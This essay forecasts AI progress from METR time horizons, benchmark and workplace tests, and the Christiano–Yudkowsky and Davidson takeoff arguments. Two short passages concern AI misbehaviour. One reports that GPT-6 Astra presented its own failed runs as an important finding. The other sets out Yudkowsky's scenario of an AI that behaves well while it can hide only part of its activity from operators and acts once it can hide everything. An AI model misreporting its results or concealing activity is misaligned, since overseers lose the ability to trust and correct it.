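Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which matters little in itself. METR instead measures how long humans take to do tasks that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. Tadepalli used this figure to estimate how fast capability grows. Kwa and colleagues (2025) named it the AI's 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

METR's test suite had 228 tasks by January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used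 an expert's estimate instead.

AI agents usually attempt each task six times. METR then fits a curve for each AI:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. If an AI's horizon is two hours and its β is 0.6, it should succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks and 14% of 16-hour ones. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

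A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents typically work several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

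### The 2026 estimates and where they lead

METR's January estimates cover the first four models below. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest update and has much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the result for GPT-6 Astra.

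| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | Not given |

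Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the November update.

The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had timed better professionals on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling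 time.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that time horizons on a separate machine-learning benchmark double every 4.8 months, a pace similar to METR's. But its time horizons are much longer, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 (seven times METR's figure) and about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (three times METR's figure).

If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours after 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months, in July 2028. If the starting level is off by a factor of 2.3, that date would shift by only about four months either way. A return to the seven-month pace would delay it to early 2030, so most of the uncertainty is about whether the recent pace lasts. Requiring 80% reliability would add about another eight months if the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as in the example above.

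Forecasts of this kind have recently been too low. In January 2026 Cotra extended the long-run trend, allowing for some acceleration, and forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median within weeks, and by November the estimate was near 40 hours.

### Brains and networks on one scale

Some forecasters compare brains and artificial networks by the computation they use to learn, counting everything a brain computes between birth and adulthood as its training run. Common estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain performs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time, with 10<sup>24</sup> as a middle value.

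The same calculation ranks animals roughly as people would by intelligence, with roundworms at the bottom, followed by bees, cats and ravens. In 2022 one forecaster placed artificial networks on this scale, extrapolated the growth in training runs, and expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032. The argument for this approach is that people may differ from apes mostly in brain size, a long childhood and language. If so, more training might produce a similar gain in machines.

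The comparison was roughly right about when AI would become broadly useful. Training GPT-3, which could write passable essays, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020, close to the middle value for a person. But training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 500 times the middle value, and it still fell short of people at many tasks. Either artificial networks get less out of each operation than brains do, or performance depends on more than computation.

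Both are plausible. A person who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 3 billion words in 30 years. Chinchilla trained on hundreds of times more text, so people clearly learn more from each word, though they also start with whatever evolution put into the genome, which this calculation omits. Computation also helps only when it goes into learning. Cryptocurrency mining, for example, has used more computation than any brain without the machines learning anything.

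The method is imprecise even as a rough guide to dates. The high estimate for a human brain is 10,000 times the low one. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would take nearly seven years to get from the low estimate to the high one.

### From the trends to human level

A model's abilities may not improve smoothly even when its loss does. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. As a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90%, then 95% and 99%, its chance of getting the calculation right rises from 1% to 12%, then 36% and 82%. Someone who looked only at the final answers would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a rapid rise.

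Time horizons partly meet this objection, because METR scores whole tasks and the trend has still been fairly smooth. But each point averages over many tasks, so particular abilities can appear abruptly without disrupting the trend. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. On their curve, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but it is unclear how hard it will be to get from a week to ten weeks.

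The measurements are also least reliable for the longest horizons. In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models solve nearly everything in a suite. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates. Proper timings would be expensive, since four attempts at a single month-long task would take four months of professional work.

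Very long horizons are also less impressive than they sound. Suppose an AI makes four fatal errors per 100 hours of work, at random, which gives it a 50% horizon of about 17 hours. If it makes one fewer each year, the horizon rises to 23, 35 and 69 hours, and after four years it is infinite, even though the error rate has fallen by the same amount each year. As Ord argues, even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on that kind of task. Horizons are measured in human working time, so they can't show how far an AI has surpassed what people can do at all.

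The most serious objection to extending the trend is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, an inference METR itself warns against. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of leaving the scoring to a program.

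METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design AI tests that METR's researchers could use, and the staff found none of the designs good enough. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improved somewhat on the design task. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

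Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The first figure implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours on such research tasks, or at most a tenth of a work week.

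The difference is larger at 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizon estimates derived from METR's results are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google when compared with internal data. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's own account from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), sounds more favourable. It describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This doesn't contradict Naam, since much of the work in a research company is not well defined, and doing some tasks of a given length is a lower standard than doing 80% of them.

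Someone who trusts the trend could reply that such a gap is only a delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed in length. If progress on real research work kept the same pace, a 33-fold gap would take five doublings to close, or about 18 months.

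Naam's figures count against that reply, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Growth was probably slower because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction, and it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. Developers may find a way to train models on work like that, and the progress on METR's design task is a small sign that they can. But METR has too few judgement tasks to fit a trend.

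## Which gaps have closed and which remain

Time horizons track AI's overall progress on one broad kind of work. Sceptics have often named specific abilities that AI lacked and doubted that it would soon acquire them. AI now does very well on some of these and still poorly on others.

| Ability | Earlier result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | About 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
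| Novel puzzles | Under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 99.9%, under easier conditions (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Learning from few examples | About 3% on ARC-AGI-2 (o3, April 2025) | About 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| Learning on the job | 21% of research attempts still improving in the last quarter of the computing budget (GPT-5) | 43% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Choosing good experiments | 0.07 times an expert's efficiency (o1) | 2.3 times (Claude Opus 5.5) |
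| Open-ended professional work | 2.5% of freelance projects acceptable (2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) |
| Physical skill | First fully driverless taxis open to the public, in part of Phoenix (2020) | Over half a million driverless rides a week, but none on freeways (Waymo, November 2026) |

### Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level math problems whose answers a computer can check. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported GPT-6 Astra's score when the model came out. The gap in research-level math has also closed outside the test, since language models have helped prove famous conjectures.

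François Chollet built the ARC puzzles to test his idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so the player must discover the goal by experiment.

The 99.9% figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page. According to MindStudio, a software company, OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and compared the result with older models' results from less favourable conditions. Some of the jump from under 1% may therefore be due to the adapter. Using it still seems fair, because people playing a game also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. MindStudio adds that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a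 genuine step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

Models compare less well with people on commercial games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. In six months the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting they still won at most 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. A sequel came out in 2026, so models had read much less about it. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. The model can evidently learn a fairly new game, though not nearly as well as the best people can.

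### Learning, memory and physical skill

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure all the main mental abilities together. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10 points, drawing on a theory that psychologists developed from decades of human test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
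|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics because the standard is an educated adult, not a research mathematician. The total score is a poor basis for a forecast. It rose by 30 points in 29 months and would reach 100 in early 2029 at that pace, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all. Adding equally weighted scores also hides how serious a missing ability can be. GPT-5 would get zero if the ten scores were multiplied instead. A commenter on Epoch AI's work, discussed below, mentions an alternative score that penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5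 roughly 24% instead of 57%.

That zero is for storing long-term memories, which people need to learn on the job. Developers usually stop changing a network's adjustable values when training ends, so during a task the model can learn only from the text in front of it, including its own notes. Good notes help a lot, and judging by the figures for research attempts, recent models make better use of a long project than older ones did. But a person who has done a job for a year knows many things that nobody wrote down.

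Progress on learning from few examples is also partial. Models can now infer the rule of an ARC puzzle from two or three examples, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The difference also shows in driving, which most people learn in under 100 hours. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, or about 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour. In November the company still had to pause freeway rides after several cars entered a construction closure.

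Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so slow learning hasn't prevented them from driving safely in the places they serve. This is weaker evidence about physical skill in general, because driving doesn't involve picking things up. Hendrycks and colleagues leave bodily skills out of their definition of AGI.

### Choosing experiments

Research taste is the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the last two of these skills in *TasteVal*. They gave models eight new AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept the problems secret so that nobody could train on them.

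The model under test described each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported back. This separated the quality of the tested model's ideas from its programming skill. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computation or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. After 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, at least two experts worked on each problem, under the same limits and with the same coding model. The best human attempt became the standard for that problem. If a model took 20 hours of computation to match a score that the expert needed 40 hours to reach, it was twice as efficient.

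The best of 20 models, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards, while the quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models now reach a given result much more quickly, but the best result they can reach has improved more slowly. Efficiency may matter more for AI research as a whole, because chips for experiments are scarce.

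The models' method still has weaknesses. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between runs, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Models are also improving more slowly at predicting what an experiment will show. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

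Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found no components that were new to the literature, even in the experts' solutions. About 72% of the experts' solutions combined published methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% modified a component. Sceptics often say that models only recombine existing ideas, but on problems of this size, a lack of invention doesn't distinguish AI from capable researchers. It might on larger problems, where occasional inventions account for much of the progress.

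Models do worse when they have to judge ideas without trying them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested Fable 5 on pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would score 50%, so the model beat chance by 10 percentage points, compared with an estimated 27 for human researchers.

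*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals using only literature available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 of these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on specific approaches. The test penalises good ideas that no human pursued, so it measures resemblance to human researchers more directly than it measures quality.

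TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which may be the hardest part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn nonetheless put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. This raised the model's probability that better taste alone would produce an intelligence explosion from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on problems that fit on one chip.

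### Professional work

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' jobs. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

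Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on the marking scheme. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was studying so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

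In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two new ones. None met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models came closest to the employee standard when they analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

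An average of 82% is compatible with passing zero tasks, because one mistake can spoil a whole task, as in a long calculation. Passes could therefore stay rare until shortly before they become common.

Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the results. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop the tasks that models can do, "no model passes any task" could remain true for years while AI takes over more of the work.

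The Remote Labor Index provides a larger sample, made up of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Fable 5, which still failed on about five projects in six. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the gain isn't all due to the models.

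### Checkable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. The limits of reinforcement learning are a plausible reason for such a gap. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this description well, since it scored 97.6% in research mathematics but failed to plan a sound pilot experiment.

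The gap is large, but that doesn't settle whether it is growing. Suppose scores on checkable tasks go from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% in successive years, and scores on open-ended tasks follow the same path two years later. The difference between them grows from 19 points to 45 and then 60, before shrinking to 45 and 19. Someone who looked only at the first half would see the gap widening, even though open-ended tasks were always two years behind. The claim bears on the speed of takeoff only if the delay is getting longer.

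Some evidence suggests it isn't. The success rate on freelance projects, which human judges assessed without an automatic score, rose about sixfold. Fable 5.2 also scored 82% on Epoch's test, well above the 65% that Fable 5.1 scored a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this more directly by hiding the scoring method for four of their problems, so models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell to 49% of its normal level, and the older Opus 4.5's fell to 40%. The newer model lost a slightly smaller share of its efficiency, whereas it would have lost a larger share if the gap were growing. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. Each problem also still had a definite hidden score, which many real projects lack.

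AI progress also varies a lot among tasks whose answers a computer can check, so checkability is evidently only one of the things that determine how fast AI improves. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a modest gain compared with those in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

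The strongest evidence for a lengthening delay is still Naam's finding that time horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew more slowly than expected from METR's trend. The finding concerns the kind of work that matters most to takeoff, but it covers only a few months. On balance, Kapoor and colleagues are right that the gap is large, but it is too early to tell whether open-ended work is falling further behind.

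### Estimating the time to close each gap

In 2025, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic explicitly accounted for such gaps in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, using a method they called "benchmarks and gaps". They wanted to predict the arrival of the first "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming in AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers.

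The method starts from a benchmark that AI seems likely to master soon, in this case RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems that human experts also worked on for eight hours at a time. It estimates when AI will reach the top of that benchmark, then lists the gaps that would still separate it from a superhuman coder. These include longer projects, large and complicated codebases, working without outside feedback, managing several projects at once, low cost, and any gaps nobody has thought of. For each gap, the method estimates how much longer it would take to close after the earlier ones. It then adds these times together and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

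Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI masters the benchmark in January 2027, and that closing the gaps then takes 12 months for longer projects, 4 for complicated code, 6 for missing feedback, 2 for several projects at once, 6 for cost and 6 for unforeseen gaps. The total is 36 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in January 2030. If AI doubles the pace of research from the start, the coder arrives in July 2028. If the unforeseen gaps take 30 months instead of 6 and AI doesn't speed up research, the coder arrives in January 2032.

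The method is very useful because it requires forecasters to list what is missing, so critics can challenge each entry separately. But most of the entries are guesses, including the last, which covers things the forecaster hasn't imagined.

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. Hiding the scoring method roughly halved Opus 5.0's efficiency on TasteVal, where efficiency doubles every three months, so hiding it set the model back about three months. The statistical interval on the drop corresponds to a delay of between zero and about seven months. This measures one part of Lifland and Jurkovic's much broader gap for missing feedback, which also covered projects whose success nobody can measure for a long time.

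### What a shrinking list is worth

People who expect a fast takeoff often argue that whenever sceptics name something AI can't do, AI does it within a year or two, and the sceptics name something else. By this argument, AI will soon do the remaining things too, and nothing important will then separate it from people.

The record of closing gaps is less impressive than it looks if the people who list the gaps tend to pick ones that are easy to close. A gap usually becomes well known because somebody builds a test for it, and people mostly build tests they can score. Developers can then train on similar problems. A well-known gap therefore attracts money and provides a training signal, while a skill that is hard to score, such as knowing which colleagues' opinions to trust, does neither. Sceptics also have a good reason to name new gaps. If a machine passes a test of general intelligence but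 still can't do an office job, the test measured something narrower than its designers had hoped.

Even so, we should learn something from how often AI closes the gaps people name. Suppose that AI closes 80% of named gaps within two years if current methods are enough for human-level AI, and only 40% if they aren't. If AI then closes four out of five gaps in that time, the odds that current methods are enough should rise about fivefold. But if people name only easy gaps, AI would close about 80% of them in either case, and the same record shouldn't change the odds. The real situation is probably between these two, so the record should raise the odds, but by less than fivefold.

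Secret tests and real work are better evidence of ability than famous benchmarks, because developers can't prepare models for them as directly. On that evidence, the gap in mathematics has closed, and the gap in designing small experiments probably has too. The gaps in professional work are narrowing but still wide. There is even less evidence about long-term memory, which may be hard to improve by the usual methods. For example, a model that practises month-long projects and learns only whether each one succeeded gets feedback just once a month.

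## Whether a subhuman stage would slow the takeoff

An AI that can't learn on the job can still do a lot of useful work. People who expect a slow takeoff think that imperfect systems like this will transform the world over several years before anyone builds a superintelligence. For that to happen, the weaker systems have to come first and have large effects, and the step from them to much stronger systems has to take years.

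### Christiano's argument

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The worse one would bring almost as much economic growth and military power, so the world would already be changing very fast when the better one arrived. Investors would also have a good reason to fund the worse one. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits.

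In an online discussion of this argument (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano doubted that one project would leap far ahead of the others, because big jumps tend to happen where few people have tried hard. The Go program Zen, for example, was mostly one programmer's work, so a large team at DeepMind could quickly do much better. In an industry that has invested trillions of dollars, competitors will already have found the easy improvements.

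He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. If some prototype could reach superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and that system would have reached superintelligence first.

Even this "slow" takeoff ends quickly. Christiano looks for the point when people and AI together make progress in AI twice as fast as people alone would. The speed might double again six months later, and again three months after that. He disagrees with people who expect a fast takeoff mostly about how much happens before that point. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate.

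### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems come first, but thinks this may not matter, because having most of a technology can bring very little of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

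The world outside the laboratory also has thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little if testing and approval take most of the time. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason to behave well and wait, but it might act once it could hide everything. Yudkowsky therefore expects regulation and slow institutions to keep economic growth near its usual rate until an AI can get around them. Christiano thinks it unlikely that the whole world would refuse to build more factories, solar panels and robots.

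Yudkowsky's objection about self-improvement uses another fact about reactors. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. If every generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, 1,000 neutrons will die out within 10,000 generations. If every generation is 1.001 times as large, they will grow to about 22 million. So AI that is slightly too weak to sustain its own improvement could look much like AI that is just strong enough, but the two could then behave very differently.

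This shows that a tiny difference can determine whether growth happens, but not that the growth is fast. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, their number takes 693 generations to double. That is almost no time in a bomb or a reactor, but if a generation of AI took a month, doubling would take 58 years. Growth would become fast only once each generation was much larger than the last. If AI's contribution to research rises gradually, reaching that point will take time, as Christiano says. If it rises suddenly, the cause must be something other than the threshold.

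Christiano also answers Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees. He thinks chimps are nearly useless as workers because evolution never selected them for usefulness, whereas developers will make even their weak systems as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replies that the comparison still shows that a small design change can have an enormous effect. Both can be right, since developers may get plenty of use from weak systems and then find such a change anyway.

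Yudkowsky's examples show that slightly worse technology doesn't always have a slightly smaller effect. To find out whether it does in AI, we have to look at what weaker AI systems have done.

### What AI earns

In 2021, Christiano said that the huge investments he expected before takeoff would be driven largely by hopes rather than existing profits, but that AI revenues would also be "probably in the trillions". He thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just from money that technology companies already spent on research.

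In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). That was more than the $16.3 billion Anthropic made in the first half of the year (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026).

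The two companies' combined revenue was about $108 billion a year, so it would have to grow roughly ninefold to reach even $1 trillion. At the previous year's growth rate, between five- and sixfold, it would get there around the end of 2027, or in late 2029 if growth slowed to a doubling every year. Growth may already be slowing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales rate hadn't changed in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

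So far, Christiano was right that weak AI would earn a lot of money, but a takeoff starting in early 2027 would come well before the trillions he expected. He underestimated how fast revenue could grow in at least one area. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would quickly reach some figure below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else". Five doublings would bring Codex's revenue to less than $320 million a year. If programming accounts for even 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn, AI programming tools make over $1 billion a year.

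Some people count this growth as evidence for a slow takeoff. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might think AI's annual revenue beforehand could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Revenue has now passed four of those steps. On that view, it had only a one in three chance of getting this far, but if the takeoff is slow, it was almost certain to. The odds should therefore shift by a factor of three towards a slow takeoff.

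The usual reply is that believing in fast takeoff doesn't imply anything about the revenue of systems that aren't real AGI. Byrnes can consistently say this because he expects a different kind of AI to lead to superintelligence with almost no intermediate stage. But someone who expects language models themselves to take off suddenly can't, because on that view the revenue comes from early versions of the systems that will take off.

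### Davidson's model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy tries to calculate how long the last part of the subhuman stage will take. The model measures AI by the "effective" computing power that goes into the largest training run:

$$\text{effective computing power} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars}$$

Software that gets the same result from half as many operations doubles effective computing power, just as doubling the number of chips does. Davidson then needs to know how much more effective computing power it takes to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, and how fast effective computing power will grow between those two stages.

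Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do all tasks would take 10,000 times as much computation as training one to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. If getting from 20% of tasks to all of them takes two more improvements of that size, the factor is about 90,000. Evidence from human brains points to a smaller factor. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolated "heroically", this implies that a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points. An artificial network ten times as large may need a hundred times as much computation to train.

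If some work can be learned only by practising on month-long tasks, the factor would be over 100,000. On the other hand, companies find it hard to hand over a fifth of somebody's job because the tasks depend on each other, so an AI that could take on 20% without much reorganisation might be close to taking on the whole job.

For the second input, Davidson expects effective computing power to grow about fivefold a year at first, partly because developers can devote a rising share of the world's chips to their largest training run. Once that share stops rising, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. Raising the share provides the first tenfold increase fairly quickly, but the remaining 1,000-fold increase takes more than seven years, so the full 10,000-fold increase takes about eight. If only a 100-fold increase were needed, it would take two or three years.

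None of this yet includes any help from AI. Davidson's assumption about that help is what matters most for the argument from complexity. If AI does half the tasks in a research field, the researchers can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done on each. That doubles output as long as AI keeps pace on its own half. If AI does far more than that, output rises further, until the human half holds everything up. For a share *x* of tasks, the increase lies between

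$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's guess about how badly unautomated tasks hold the rest up.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | Smallest increase in research | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

These are immediate increases, which diminishing returns wear down over time. The full model also makes software research wait for chips to run experiments, and hardware research wait for machinery. Even so, automation makes a big difference to how long the takeoff lasts:

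| Version | Time from 20% of tasks to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model without help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs | 3 years |

Davidson's own forecast, which allows for factors the model leaves out, also has a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

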